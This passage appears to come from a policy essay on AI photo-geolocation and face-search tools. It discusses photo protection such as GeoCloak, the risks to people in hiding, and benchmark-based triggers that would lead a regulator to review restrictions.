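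A photo-sharing site could spare users the effort of protecting their photos by offering protection at upload. It should be optional, because a false road sign would ruin a photo that a reporter needs as evidence, and many people want others to know where they are. For most users, the easiest advice to follow from this research is to crop out signs, house numbers and shop names. When GeoCloak succeeded in hiding only the city, the most common edit was erasing an object.

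### Harms that people cannot adapt to in time

Photo protection does nothing for pictures that other people have already copied. A woman who moves away from a violent partner can take care with new posts, but her neighbour may upload photos of a street party, just as relatives had posted the names of Robins's daughters. The danger also long predates current models. Wang and colleagues mention a man who used a Japanese singer's selfies to work out where she lived and then assaulted her, a case that The Times reported in 2019.

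Faces are even harder to protect than locations. Researchers have altered photos to confuse face recognition, much as GeoCloak confuses geolocation, but this doesn't help much if an index already has a clear portrait. People can opt out of some search engines, but they can't track down every copy of a school photograph.

Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, that the necessary changes may be too hard, and that someone might discover a way to make models that are already public suddenly more dangerous. She still prefers adaptation to a permanent clampdown, but adaptation does little for a victim who cannot adapt. Restrictions on address tools and face indexes protect such a victim, so a regulator should keep them even while it spends money on resilience.

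### When to review a restriction

Because models change every few months, a regulator should decide in advance what would make it reopen a decision. Three kinds of evidence should trigger a review, but none should end a restriction automatically.

1. A general-purpose model matches the specialist tool on the agreed test, at the precision that matters for the harm. In Wu and colleagues' results on Im2GPS3k, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 30.9% of photos in the right city and GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation tool, placed 30.7%. This would trigger a review of a restriction on city-level answers. It says nothing about addresses.

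2. An open-weight model comes within a stated margin of the specialist. The regulator needs a margin because nobody can withdraw the model once it has caught up. A sensible margin is the progress that open models would make while the regulator changes the rules. If they gain 8 points a year and a rule takes nine months to change, the margin is 6 points. GeoVista scored 18.9% on the same photos, nearly 12 points behind GeoSeer, so it wouldn't trigger a review.

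3. There is evidence that excluded users are switching. It could come from developers' threat reports, from the tools police find on suspects' devices, or from organisations that help stalking victims. One case shows that switching is possible, while a steady rise suggests that the restriction is losing its effect. Few reports may just mean that nobody is looking.

The test needs enough photos to limit random error. Wu and colleagues' comparison used about 230, so chance could move each score by about 6 points either way. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 2,000 photos. The regulator should also fix the margin before seeing the scores, or a vendor who wants to drop vetting will argue for a wider one.

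In a face search review, the first trigger should cover public face search engines as well as general models, because a new rival to PimEyes would weaken Clearview's restriction more than a better chatbot would. If such a rival appears, the review should consider acting against it before considering whether to relax Clearview's vetting.

A fixed review date is a useful backstop, since all three triggers depend on someone running tests or collecting reports. An automatic expiry date, like the one on the American satellite imagery rule, forces a decision but can end a useful rule because nobody acted. It would be safer to review each restriction every year and leave it in force until the regulator decides. The review should include rerunning the photo-protection tests on the newest models, so that people in hiding don't rely on a tool that has stopped working.
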